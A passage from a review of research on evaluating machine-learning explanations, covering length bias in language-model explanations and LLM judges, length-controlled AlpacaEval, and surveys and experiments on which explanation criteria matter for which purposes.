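In their example, a model predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack. A feature attribution shows that cholesterol contributed most to the prediction, so the patient may think that lowering it is enough. A counterfactual shows that lower blood pressure combined with more exercise would change the prediction. On its own, the counterfactual might suggest that blood pressure and exercise matter most, but the attribution corrects that impression.

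A good second explanation, on this proposal, adds something new, may give a broader or closer view, avoids repetition, and shares enough context with the first for people to connect the two. The researchers express the balance between novelty and overlap as

$$IG(Y, X) = H(Y) - I(X; Y),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the amount of intelligible information in the second explanation, $I(X; Y)$ is what it shares with the first, and $IG$ is what it adds. Suppose an attribution and a counterfactual each contain ten units of information and share three. The second then adds seven. A pair with nothing in common would add ten, but Xuan and colleagues consider that worse because people may not see how the two explanations fit together. The best pair therefore does not have the highest possible gain.

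These formulas can't yet rank real explanations. The paper suggests that $H$ could depend on length, the number of features and new concepts, and that it should grow more slowly as an explanation gets longer. But it gives no procedure for calculating $H$ or the overlap. The experiments with named concepts suggest that how much information is intelligible also depends on the reader.

Using judgement to choose which explanations to pair can also be difficult. In 2023, Xuan and colleagues suggested adding feature importance to counterfactuals. The feature importance in that study described the whole model. In 2025, they gave this combination as an example of a pair that people may struggle to connect, because a counterfactual explains a single case while the feature importance covers all cases. They recommended an attribution for the individual case instead.

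The applicant could receive both her counterfactual and the attribution that assigns 0.6 of the refusal to debt and most of the rest to missed payments. She would then have a target and know that her missed payments had counted against her. But she would also have more to read and a second idea to understand. The combination might also lead her to new wrong conclusions, for example that clearing half of the debt would remove 0.3 of the refusal.

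Xuan and colleagues have not yet tested the proposal on users. They plan to compare pairs of explanations with single explanations that come with a statement of their limits, and to measure the effects on trust and mental effort.

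## Explanations written by language models: length, confidence and usefulness

Most of the explanations discussed so far came from procedures that limit their length. An attribution has one entry per feature, and a proof trace has one line per step. A language model can write an explanation of any requested length for any answer, including a wrong one. Its explanations can therefore get longer without becoming more informative, which makes a preference for longer ones a worse guide to how informative they are.

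### Nine words or a hundred

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024, journal version 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues studied how longer explanations affect people's confidence in a model's answers. In the main experiment, 179 people each saw 40 exam or trivia questions, each with an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The questions were hard, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

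The researchers varied explanation length through their instructions to the models. They set no limit for the long explanations, which had a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model. For the short ones, they asked for as few words as possible and got 24 to 34. A third version gave no reasons, only a sentence of about nine words such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." They also told the models to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure, regardless of their actual confidence.

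People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and least confident in answers with no reasons. The evidence for both differences was strong, with Bayes factors of 25 and over 100. (A Bayes factor of 25 means the data are 25 times more probable if there is a difference than if there is none.) Answers with and without reasons differ in content as well as length, so the comparison between long and short explanations is better evidence about length.

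The longer explanations did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the chance that someone was more confident in the right one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The data favour no difference between the two conditions by about four to one.

Longer explanations were unlikely to help readers judge the answers in this study, because the model had to argue for whatever level of confidence the researchers had assigned. In one case, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity after they collide and stick together. When told to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions.

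But people also did badly with the models' default explanations, scoring only 0.59 to 0.60 on the same measure. The models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities they gave to possible answers, scored 0.75 to 0.78. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the explanation's tone matched this internal confidence, people's scores rose to between 0.65 and 0.69. Briefly stating how sure the model was seems to have helped people more than giving a paragraph of reasons. People's own answers to the exam questions still did not improve, probably because they rarely knew enough to replace an answer they doubted.

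This experiment measured people's confidence in an answer, not their preference for its explanation. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that the two are connected. Developers train language models on people's choices between responses, and people tend to choose detailed ones, so the models may learn to write explanations that are more convincing than they should be.

Later work supports the concern about confidence. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, right or wrong. Explanations improved people's accuracy when the model was right and reduced it when the model was wrong. With an explanation but no sources, people answered 78.2% of questions correctly in the first case and 17.2% in the second. Explanations also made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

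The content of the explanation can reduce this problem. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people were less likely to believe a wrong answer when the explanation gave points for and against it. The benefit was small among people who said they already knew the answer. They trusted wrong answers 28.6% of the time with two-sided explanations and 33.3% of the time with one-sided ones. They were also less accurate with two-sided explanations (61.5%, compared with 76.9%).

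Choosing the simpler text can also be a mistake. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) compared the model-written plans that people preferred with the plans that helped them solve problems. In one case every user rejected the more helpful plan, perhaps because it looked redundant. In another, users preferred a plan with a single search query, which failed when one of them tried it. A plan with two smaller queries gave perfect accuracy. This difference would have been hard to predict from reading the plans.

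### Judges that favour longer text

Researchers often use a language model instead of people to score explanations and other text, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. This is cheap, but the model can give longer text higher scores because of its length. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models trained to predict human preferences scored longer responses higher even when the extra text did not make them more helpful.

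A judge biased towards longer explanations rewards a fourth sentence even if it repeats the third. Sparsity metrics make the opposite error, penalising a fourth reason for refusing a loan even if the applicant needs to know it.

The best-known correction for length bias was made in 2024 to AlpacaEval, a test of how well language models follow instructions. GPT-4 Turbo judged each model's responses to 805 instructions against those of a baseline model, and the model's win rate was the share of comparisons it won. AlpacaEval's developers had not originally controlled for length, because people in their data also tended to prefer longer responses. But once the test became a public leaderboard, other developers could raise their models' scores by making them wordier.

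Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what each win rate would be if the two responses had the same length. They fitted a formula to the judge's verdicts, which in simplified form is

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q + \phi \tanh d)}}.$$

Here $q$ is how much better the model does than the baseline for reasons other than length, allowing for the difficulty of the instruction. The length difference $d$ is in standard deviations, and $\phi$ is how strongly length affects the verdict. Because $\tanh$ levels off, each further increase in length counts for less. The corrected win rate is $P$ recalculated with $d$ set to zero.

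If $q$ is 0.2, $\phi$ is 1 and the model's response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the formula gives the model a 72% chance of winning. With $d$ at zero, this falls to 55%, so most of the model's apparent advantage came from length.

When the researchers asked the baseline model for concise or detailed responses, its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. The correction also raised the leaderboard's rank correlation, from 0.94 to 0.98, with a leaderboard based on people's votes.

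But the formula cannot distinguish padding from useful content. If a model's longer responses win because they include a step that its shorter ones omit, $\phi$ will capture some of this benefit and the correction will remove it. The remaining difference between 41.9% and 51.6% could be leftover bias, or the concise responses could have been slightly worse because they left something out.

The length correction could also be exploited. When Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's responses to a few characters, the uncorrected win rate was only 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9% because the formula attributed the losses to length. A safeguard reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that one model's corrected win rate could still vary between 23% and 29% depending on the length instructions.

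### Length bias in 2026

Measurements from 2026 give conflicting evidence on whether length bias persists. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 2,391 pairs of responses. The correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. They recommend giving length bias less attention in standard comparisons, but warn that their result may not hold for other tasks or instructions.

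Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested the effect of length alone by giving five language models 50 pairs of answers to judge. In each pair, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. The score is the share of pairs in which the model chose the padded answer minus the share in which it chose the original. It was 0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter answer at −0.12. With 50 pairs, −0.12 is a difference of only six pairs, so Claude may also be neutral.

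In another 25 pairs, Soumik cut a complete answer to about 40% of its length and paired it with the original. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. The judges that favoured padding could therefore detect missing content, but they also rewarded extra text that added no content.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares the choices of language-model judges with people's in several languages. GPT-4o-mini chose longer responses 11.3 percentage points more often than people did, while two smaller models chose them about 2 points less often. When people rated two responses as equal and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer one 68.7% of the time.

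All three studies included Llama 3.3 70B.

| Study | Measure | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | Correlation between length difference and verdict | 0.001 |
| Soumik | Preference for padded answers, from −1 to 1 | 0.44 |
| *PRIMEAPE* | Choice of longer responses compared with people | 9.9 points more often |

The age of the judges can't explain the disagreement, since the model is the same in each case, but the measures differ. Longer answers are often better because they contain more, so even an unbiased judge would probably choose them somewhat more often. A correlation of zero is therefore not clear evidence of fairness.

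The correlations are also suspiciously small. Even if length had no effect, a correlation based on 2,391 comparisons would typically differ from zero by about 0.02 by chance, yet all 21 are closer to zero than that. This is surprising even though the judges saw the same pairs and their results are therefore not independent. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, and a calculation that reversed the lengths but not the verdicts would cancel out a real preference. It is unclear whether this happened, but such mistakes are easy to make. Soumik corrected an earlier calculation that confused the longer answer with the answer in a particular position, and in one passage of his paper he still writes that all five judges preferred shorter answers.

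The tests with padding and with human choices are better evidence. They suggest that some widely used judges still favour length, but they do not cover the newest models in the first study.

### Explaining why a program failed

A judge's score is more informative if we can compare it with what happens when someone uses the explanation. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026) made this comparison for explanations of software bugs. They took 12 bugs from real Java projects, translated them into Python and asked three language models to explain why each program failed a test. They varied the information the models received, such as the code, the failing test and the documentation. Each model then tried to fix the bugs with and without its explanations.

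Every explanation got a pass or fail on six criteria, so its total score was between 0 and 6:

- readability, which requires a US school grade level of 12 or below on a standard formula
- problem identification, or finding the right fault
- clarity, or giving a coherent chain from the fault to the failure
- actionability, or suggesting concrete next steps
- contextual adequacy, which requires at least two references to specific code
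- brevity

A program calculated readability and contextual adequacy, and a language model judged the other four. To check these judgements, 12 people with a software background rated 24 of the explanations. The table averages the results from the three models used as judges.

| Criterion | Passed by people | Passed by models | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem identification | 91% | 93% | 86% |
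| Clarity | 78% | 93% | 74% |
| Actionability | 90% | 96% | 88% |
| Brevity | 58% | 90% | 58% |

Porbeck and colleagues conclude that the models are a reliable substitute for people on the first three criteria but not on brevity. The table doesn't support their conclusion about the first three, where agreement was high mainly because people and models passed nearly everything. A judge that passed every explanation would have agreed with people 91%, 78%, 90% and 58% of the time on the four criteria, matching or slightly beating the models on each.

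The sample also contained few bad explanations. The reported votes imply that at least half of the participants passed each explanation on each of the first three criteria. The check therefore can't show whether the models would notice an explanation that blamed the wrong line of code.

Brevity was the only criterion on which people often rated explanations as failing, and the models mostly missed these failures. But people were not unanimous about the brevity of any of the 24 explanations, and they found brevity the hardest of the four criteria to judge.

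### Better explanations and successful repairs

The next table shows how often the models fixed the bugs in the largest set of runs, where most explanations used three types of information. A fix counted as successful if the program then passed the test it had failed.

| Model | No explanation | Lowest-scoring quarter of explanations | Highest-scoring quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 31% | 35% | 58% |
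| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50% | 34% | 89% |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 42% | 38% | 71% |

Fixes were much more common with high-scoring explanations than with low-scoring ones (p < .001 for all three models). DeepSeek did worse with a low-scoring explanation than with none. The low-scoring explanations may have misled the model, but there were only 36 attempts without an explanation, so the drop could also be due to chance.

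The results do not show that better explanations caused the extra repairs. Some bugs are probably easier both to explain and to fix, and the quarters mix attempts on different bugs. The same model also wrote the explanation, judged it and attempted the repair, so a model that understood a bug would tend to do well at all three. Comparing good and bad explanations of the same bug would help separate these possibilities. The p-values also assume that hundreds of attempts on 12 bugs are independent.

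Another problem is that the scores for gpt-5-mini are inconsistent. In the check against human ratings, it passed its own explanations on an average of about 3.5 of the four criteria it judged. In the main experiment, its explanations based on the same full set of information averaged only 1.4 out of 6. The human check covered eight of the 12 bugs, but this can't explain the gap, because the average across all 12 would have been at least 2.3 even if the explanations of the other four had failed every criterion.

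### Did brevity earn its place?

Porbeck and colleagues report that problem identification, clarity and actionability were most strongly related to successful repair, and they call readability, contextual adequacy and brevity weaker indicators. They give repair rates only for the total score, so they provide no figure showing that explanations that met the brevity criterion led to more repairs. Their description suggests that the relation was weak at best.

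Lenient ratings may partly explain why brevity predicted little. In the human check, the models passed 90% of explanations on brevity, including many that people considered too long. If they were as lenient in the main experiment, the brevity ratings would have varied too little to predict much. A stricter judge might have found a stronger relation, positive or negative.

Repair by a language model is also a poor test of whether brevity helps, because short explanations are meant to save people time and give them less to remember, and here the reader was a model. Long inputs can cause problems for models too, but we can learn little about a developer who has ten more bugs to look at from a model that fixes one after reading 300 words. To test brevity fairly, researchers could pad some explanations without changing their content and measure how quickly and accurately developers fix the bugs.

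On this evidence, brevity should not have counted as much as the other criteria in the total. An explanation that identifies the fault, shows how it causes the failure and suggests a fix is likely to help with the repair, but it could score 3 if it failed the other criteria. A short, readable explanation that mentions two lines of code but identifies the wrong one as the fault could also score 3, though it is unlikely to help.

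Giving the models more information also had mixed effects. For DeepSeek, adding the code to combinations of two types of information raised the total score by about 1.2 points, and adding the failing test raised it by about 1.0, but adding the documentation lowered it by roughly half a point.

### Equal length, different content

Suppose the bank tells our applicant in a 20-word letter that it refused her loan because of her debt. It could add 20 words that repeat the point about debt, mention her missed payments or say when the bank was founded. All three longer letters would have 40 words, so ranking by brevity would place them equally, below the original. A judge that favours length might rank all three above it. A length-controlled comparison would not help to choose among the three, because they are the same length.

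A measure of redundancy would do better. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes one called ConCISE, which compresses an answer in several ways and uses a language model to check whether the meaning survives. It should penalise the letter that repeats the point about debt, but not the inclusion of the founding date, since removing that would lose information. A metric can treat the date as useless and the missed payments as important only if it takes account of what the applicant wants to know.

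A word count measures how much the recipient of a bank's letter has to read. If two letters contain the same relevant facts, the longer one wastes more of the recipient's time. When the facts differ, the bank can't use word count to decide whether to stop at 20 words or go on to mention the missed payments.

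## Choosing criteria by purpose: a survey of experts and users

Whether the bank's letter should mention the missed payments depends on what the applicant wants to use the letter for. An applicant who plans to apply again needs to know about them, but one who only wants to check that the bank read the right file may not. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked 35 XAI experts and 32 potential users of an AI investment adviser which criteria matter for which purposes. They proposed using the answers to score explanations.

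### Six purposes and twelve criteria

They call each purpose a usage context and distinguish six. In terms of the bank's loan model, these are:

- model improvement, such as a developer finding out why the model refuses people who would have repaid
- capability assessment, such as a loan officer learning what the model does well and badly before she starts using it
- decision support, such as the same officer deciding whether to follow the model's advice on one application
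- adapting control, such as a user changing the settings or the personal data that the system works with
- domain learning, such as a trainee learning what makes borrowers default
- model auditing, such as a compliance officer checking whether the model breaks lending law

Each expert considered one of five AI applications: investments, loans, hiring, medical diagnosis or the risk that a defendant will reoffend. For each context, the experts rated the importance of twelve criteria from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). Two experts with no experience developing models skipped the model improvement context.

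The users were Mechanical Turk workers who owned financial assets. They considered only the investment adviser, and Liao and colleagues did not ask them about model improvement. Most knew little about XAI, so they first learned each criterion by choosing between two explanations of a film recommendation. They had to get at least half of these choices right to continue.

The table gives the average rating of each criterion across all the contexts a group considered.

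| Criterion | What a good explanation does | Experts | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Describes truthfully how the AI reaches its outputs | 4.30 | 4.38 |
| Translucence | Is open about its own limitations | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Uncertainty communication | Shows how sure the AI is | 4.15 | 4.26 |
| Stability | Stays consistent for similar cases | 4.01 | 4.15 |
| Interactivity | Answers follow-up questions | 3.92 | 3.91 |
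| Comprehensibility | Is easy to understand | 3.89 | 4.05 |
| Completeness | Covers everything the AI uses, or applies to many outputs | 3.70 | 3.86 |
| Actionability | Helps the user decide what to do next | 3.55 | 3.89 |
| Compactness | Gives only necessary information and does not overwhelm | 3.45 | 2.98 |
| Coherence | Agrees with what the user already knows | 3.23 | 3.71 |
| Personalization | Suits the user's needs and preferences | 3.14 | 3.88 |
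| Novelty | Tells the user something new | 2.82 | 3.04 |

Compactness ranked ninth among the experts and last among the users. This is surprising given its definition, since few people want unnecessary or overwhelming information. Comprehensibility ranked much higher in both groups, so people seem to care more about whether an explanation is easy to understand than whether it is brief. Liao and colleagues suggest that researchers might learn more by focusing on comprehensibility. They note that a compact explanation can still be hard to understand, and an explanation by example can be more intuitive than a list of features without being shorter.

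### How importance changed with purpose

The overall averages hide large differences between contexts, especially for completeness and compactness.

| Usage context | Compactness, experts | Completeness, experts | Compactness, users | Completeness, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model improvement | 3.42 | 3.67 | not asked | not asked |
| Capability assessment | 4.00 | 3.23 | 3.12 | 3.69 |
| Decision support | 3.31 | 3.11 | 2.84 | 3.59 |
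| Adapting control | 3.31 | 3.80 | 2.78 | 3.72 |
| Domain learning | 3.60 | 4.00 | 3.59 | 4.09 |
| Model auditing | 3.03 | 4.37 | 2.62 | 4.19 |

The experts' completeness rating rose from 3.11 for decision support to 4.37 for auditing, the largest change for any criterion. One expert said that completeness matters when they need to understand the whole system, which a single decision rarely requires. Another thought that leaving out some details could help people who are new to a system. This fits the experts' ratings of compactness, which were highest for capability assessment (4.00) and lowest for auditing (3.03).

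Liao and colleagues' claim that importance depends on purpose rests on the interaction between criterion and context, which tests whether changing the context affects the ratings of some criteria more than others. They report F(55, 2106) = 3.351 and p = .038, but these numbers are inconsistent. With those degrees of freedom, an F of 3.351 would give a p-value far below .001, and a p-value of .038 would require an F of about 1.4. They also report 3.351 as the F for the overall effect of context, where it roughly fits the reported p-value of .004, so someone may have copied it into the wrong place. The interaction is significant whichever number is right, but we can't tell whether the evidence for it is modest or very strong.

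After a correction for multiple comparisons, experts rated completeness significantly above compactness for auditing (p = .0001) but significantly below it for capability assessment (p = .013). Their ratings of the two criteria did not differ significantly for decision support (p = .56).

Users rated completeness above compactness in all five contexts, although the difference for capability assessment was not quite significant (p = .083). Liao and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and users in how ratings changed with context (p = .529), but with 67 people they could have missed one.

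The type of application made no significant difference to the experts' ratings (p = .371), either overall or in combination with the contexts and criteria. This is weak evidence that application type doesn't matter, because each application had only about seven experts. All five applications help people make high-stakes decisions, so the result can't be extended to films or advertisements. Ramon and colleagues found that people's preferences for specific features and counterfactuals differed between advertisements and loans.

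### Adding up the scores

Liao and colleagues suggest that developers could use the ratings to work out which purposes an explanation method suits. The developers would score the method on every criterion, multiply each score by a weight based on the criterion's importance in a given context, and add up the results. If $s_i$ is the score on criterion $i$ and $w_{i,c}$ is the weight of that criterion in context $c$, the total is

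$$S_c = \sum_i w_{i,c}\, s_i.$$

Suppose a short explanation scores 0.9 on compactness and 0.3 on completeness, and a long one scores 0.3 and 0.9. With the experts' ratings as weights, the totals for capability assessment are

$$\text{short: } 4.00 \times 0.9 + 3.23 \times 0.3 = 4.57,$$

$$\text{long: } 4.00 \times 0.3 + 3.23 \times 0.9 = 4.11.$$

For auditing, the weights are 3.03 and 4.37, so the short explanation scores 4.04 and the long one 4.84. The long explanation is therefore better for the compliance officer, although the short one is better for a loan officer getting to know the model. A metric that always rewards brevity would rank the short explanation higher for both.

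With the users' ratings, however, the long explanation scores higher in all five contexts, including capability assessment (4.26 to 3.92), because the users always rated completeness higher. A developer applying the method must therefore decide whose ratings to use. The experts know more about explanations, but almost all of them were researchers imagining someone else's task. The users were closer to the people who would use an investment adviser, but had only just learned what the criteria meant. Averaging the two groups' ratings gives the short explanation a lead of only 0.08 for capability assessment, which a slightly different mix of participants could reverse, so averaging is not a neutral solution.

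### From ratings to weights

Liao and colleagues say that the ratings can inform the weights, but they don't say to use the ratings directly as weights. Because the scale starts at 1, doing so would give a criterion that everyone called "not important" a fifth of the weight of one that everyone called "very important". For auditing, novelty would get a weight of 2.37, more than half of the 4.54 for faithfulness.

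Subtracting 1 from every rating would give unimportant criteria no weight, but it can change which explanation has the higher total. Suppose the long explanation scores 0.4 on compactness and 0.95 on completeness. For capability assessment, its total is then higher than the short explanation's with the original ratings (4.67 to 4.57) but lower after the subtraction (3.32 to 3.37). We can't determine from the survey which calculation is right.

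Participants also rated each criterion separately, so they could rate all of them as important. The conjoint method that Ramon and colleagues used would give better weights for the criteria, because it requires people to accept less of one property to get more of another.

A method's weighted totals also can't be compared directly across contexts, because some contexts have higher ratings overall. The experts' twelve ratings add up to 45.4 for capability assessment and 42.6 for auditing. An explanation that scores 0.5 on every criterion would total 22.7 for capability assessment and 21.3 for auditing, so it would wrongly appear better suited to capability assessment. Dividing each total by the sum of that context's ratings corrects this, giving 0.5 for both.

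### Comparing unlike scores

Adding scores makes sense only if a tenth of a point on one criterion is comparable to a tenth of a point on another. A developer might score compactness as the share of the model's features that an explanation omits. With 20 features, a two-feature explanation scores 0.9 and a 14-feature one scores 0.3, as in the example above. If the developer adds 15 features that the model ignores, neither explanation changes or becomes less complete, but their compactness scores rise to 0.94 and 0.60. For capability assessment, the long explanation now scores higher, 5.31 to 4.74, even though the experts' weights are the same.

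Some criteria have no usable score. For example, Liao and colleagues knew of no established way to measure how well an explanation communicates uncertainty. Leaving this criterion out of a weighted sum would give it a weight of zero, even though both experts and users rated it among the three most important.

### Trading truth for convenience

Adding scores also lets strengths make up for any weakness. For example, an auditor might have to choose between a chatbot and a printed report. The chatbot scores 0.9 on both interactivity and stability, but only 0.2 on faithfulness because it usually misdescribes the model. The report scores 0.9 on faithfulness and 0.3 on the other two. With the experts' weights for auditing, the chatbot's total is higher (7.86 to 6.40), even though faithfulness has the highest weight.

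A sensible auditor would not make that choice. A better procedure would first reject explanations below a minimum level of faithfulness and then compare the rest. However, Löfström and colleagues found no such minimum in the surveys they reviewed.

### Counting brevity twice

Liao and colleagues acknowledge that some criteria are correlated, including compactness and comprehensibility. A developer without the budget for a user study might use the number of features as a proxy for both. The two criteria's weights for auditing would then add up to 6.52, compared with 4.37 for completeness. The short explanation would score higher, 7.18 to 5.89, because the number of features is counted twice, even though experts rated completeness above both compactness and comprehensibility for auditing.

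The survey defined a complete explanation as one that either covers everything the AI uses or helps people understand many of its outputs. Covering everything usually makes an explanation longer. Helping people understand many outputs may not, since one short rule can explain thousands of decisions. Experts who gave completeness 4.00 for domain learning may have been thinking of the second meaning, in which case their rating doesn't support longer explanations.

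### What people say they need

All these calculations depend on people knowing what they would need. Liao and colleagues list this as a limitation, because opinions about imagined tasks may not match how people perceive explanations or act on them. They present the survey as a first step that covers many criteria and contexts with few resources, and they recommend follow-up experiments. The survey is a reasonable way to choose what to test, but a rating of 4.00 for compactness doesn't show that a shorter explanation would help anyone assess a system. People may also overlook criteria that help them without their noticing.

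The ratings also don't cover our refused applicant, whose purpose is not among the six. Liao and colleagues deliberately left out later goals such as contesting a decision. This might partly explain why actionability got only middling ratings, since it would probably matter most to someone trying to get a different result.

### The same purpose, different decisions

Ahn and Alikhani studied people in a position closer to hers, and their results suggest that knowing someone's purpose isn't enough to choose an explanation. In every story their participants read, someone had received an AI system's output and wanted to know the reason for it. The outputs were a refused loan, a late arrival time from a driving app, a good or bad medical result, and a welcome or unwelcome film recommendation.

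The study tested the common advice that explanations should be contrastive (comparing what happened with an alternative) and selective (mentioning only a few causes). The complete explanation, which was neither, ranked first overall, but two short comparisons did better for the refused loan. For the late arrival, a comparison between today's snowy trip and the driver's usual one did about as well as the complete explanation. For a high risk of heart disease, a comparison with a person who was not at risk did about as well too.

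Ahn and Alikhani assigned people to the decisions at random, so the groups should have been similar. But each kind of decision had only one or two stories, so a single apt comparison could have raised the ratings. In their discussion, they write that contrastive explanations were less effective when time was short or there was something to win or lose, which contradicts their results for the late arrival and the loan.

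People facing the same decision also wanted different explanations. Of the 77 participants who commented on the comparisons, 13 wanted none and 14 disliked being compared with other people. Another 17 liked comparisons with typical or similar people. A bank that gave every refused applicant the most popular explanation would therefore leave some of them dissatisfied.

It would be hard to predict what kind of explanation applicants want from their personal characteristics. People with more education found the complete explanation more understandable, but most of the reported links with personality were small. For example, people with a more rational decision-making style were slightly more motivated to examine the decision, but the standardised coefficient was 0.07, which would explain about half a percent of the differences in motivation. Ahn and Alikhani also say that people valued counterfactuals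 more when they felt able to make sense of the decision, but the coefficients they give are negative (−0.09 and −0.07), which would mean the opposite. Asking applicants what kind of explanation they want may work better than guessing from their characteristics.

### Matching measures to purposes

In *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) report on a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, where 20 researchers tried to design reusable evaluations. They started from Liao and colleagues' list of criteria and found that it lacked trust, reliance, mental effort, satisfaction and the joint performance of person and AI.

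These omissions were partly deliberate. Liao and colleagues separated the properties of an explanation, such as faithfulness, from the results of using it, such as reliance on the system, and most of the missing items are results. The separation is useful because an explanation can be faithful even if nobody reads it. But an evaluation needs to cover both, because researchers can't find out whether they have weighted the properties correctly without measuring results.

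For model improvement, Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring how much better the model becomes when the people correcting it have explanations than when they don't. They also list properties of the explanations, including faithfulness, stability and actionability, and consider end users' satisfaction less relevant. A developer may be satisfied with an explanation that doesn't help her find the fault.

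For auditing, they recommend testing whether the auditor understands the system and whether the explanations are faithful, stable and cover as many cases as possible. They consider reliance and joint performance irrelevant here, but they include the auditor's trust in the system. Increasing trust is an odd goal for an audit, because a good explanation should reduce the auditor's trust if the model discriminates.

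The seminar treated auditing and capability assessment as one context. This is probably a mistake when it comes to the length of an explanation, because the experts' ranking of compactness and completeness reversed most sharply between these two contexts. The combined list of measures includes coverage but not compactness, so it suits the compliance officer better than the loan officer who is new to the model.

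The participants also planned three studies, but the report has no results from them. One is about the fairness of an AI system that screens job applicants. The planners suggest that counterfactuals would be especially useful to the applicants, while hiring managers and watchdogs would need to see whether the model uses protected characteristics such as sex or race. These groups would need different information to assess the same capability of the same system, so a single set of weights for capability assessment would not suit them all.

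In another plan, doctors or other experts would correct a model that classifies tumours from images. They would see 20 images, about three of which the model gets wrong, and some of the experts would also see explanations. The researchers would then retrain the model on the corrections and check whether it had improved. The planners kept the number of mistakes low because they worried that more would quickly destroy the experts' trust.

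The third plan comes closest to testing decision support. A nurse has one free intensive care bed and must choose which patient gets it. She first chooses alone, then chooses again after seeing the AI's ranking of the patients by urgency, either by itself or with one of two types of explanation. The AI would be right about 80% of the time, so Stumpf and colleagues could measure both how often nurses follow bad advice and how often they reject good advice.

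Neither type of explanation in this plan has both a shorter and a longer version. Adding both versions would show whether brevity helps nurses choose the right patient. The experts' rating of 3.31 for compactness in decision support doesn't measure that.

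## Testing which properties a task needs

The nurse with one free bed would be making a realistic choice with an AI that is sometimes wrong. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) distinguish three levels of evaluation, from most to least demanding: studies of real work like hers, simplified tasks for lay people, and scores computed without people. For studies of real work, they suggest comparing how well people do with the system's explanation and with another person's.

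In a simplified task, people might predict a model's output, say what change would alter it, or choose the better of two explanations. Choosing an explanation measures preference, while the other two tasks measure performance, so two studies that use simplified tasks can lead to opposite recommendations.

Doshi-Velez and Kim want researchers to check results from each level of evaluation against the others. They imagine a table with a row for each real task, a column for each explanation method, and people's performance in the cells. One cell might record how well a decision tree with a depth of less than four helps doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30. Patterns in the table could reveal which tasks need similar explanations. They guess that the time available will matter, since a doctor at the bedside has to understand an explanation quickly and a scientist may have days.

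Each cell would need its own expensive study, so most researchers use simplified tasks or ratings instead. These substitutes are safe to use only if the explanations that do best on them also do best on the real task.

### Judging the fat on a plate

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and was right 75% of the time. It explained half of its answers with four photographs of similar plates and the other half with a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

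In the first experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would answer. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answers with both kinds of explanation, and the rest saw either the answers alone or no AI.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Judging the fat content |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the AI that showed similar plates | 62% | 37% |
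| Trusted that AI more | 58% | 35% |
| Correct when the AI erred, with similar plates | 40% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI erred, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

Preferences reversed between the two tasks, even though the people predicting the AI's answers were asked which AI they would rather use to judge fat content. Most of them chose the AI that people who judged fat content liked less. Like the experts in the survey of criteria, they were imagining a task they had not done.

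Preference was also a poor guide to performance within the second experiment. Most people preferred the ingredient lists, but they corrected the AI's mistakes more often with the similar plates (p = .01). When the AI was right, they did about equally well with both (78% with plates, 81% with ingredients). If we take these figures at face value, the plates lead to more correct answers overall when the AI is wrong more than one time in six.

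The percentages make the difference look more precise than it is. Each person saw only three AI mistakes with each kind of explanation, so fifteen percentage points is less than half a question per person. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and report the same main results.

The researchers think the reversal happened because predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making their own decision can skim it. To learn how people reasoned, they also asked 11 participants to think aloud while judging the plates. They expected this group to favour the ingredient lists too, but 8 preferred the similar plates. The researchers suspect that talking about the explanations made participants study them more closely. The result fits their account of the reversal, but a split at least this uneven would occur nearly a quarter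 of the time by chance.

The two explanations differed in kind as well as length, so developers can't use the study to decide how long an explanation should be. The study is a reason to be cautious about the evidence on rule length and model size, much of which comes from people predicting or applying a model's output.

### Explanations built to have one property

*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to begin filling in the table with less human testing. Its procedure, XAIsim2real, runs each study on simulated users first, then tests the most promising explanations on people.

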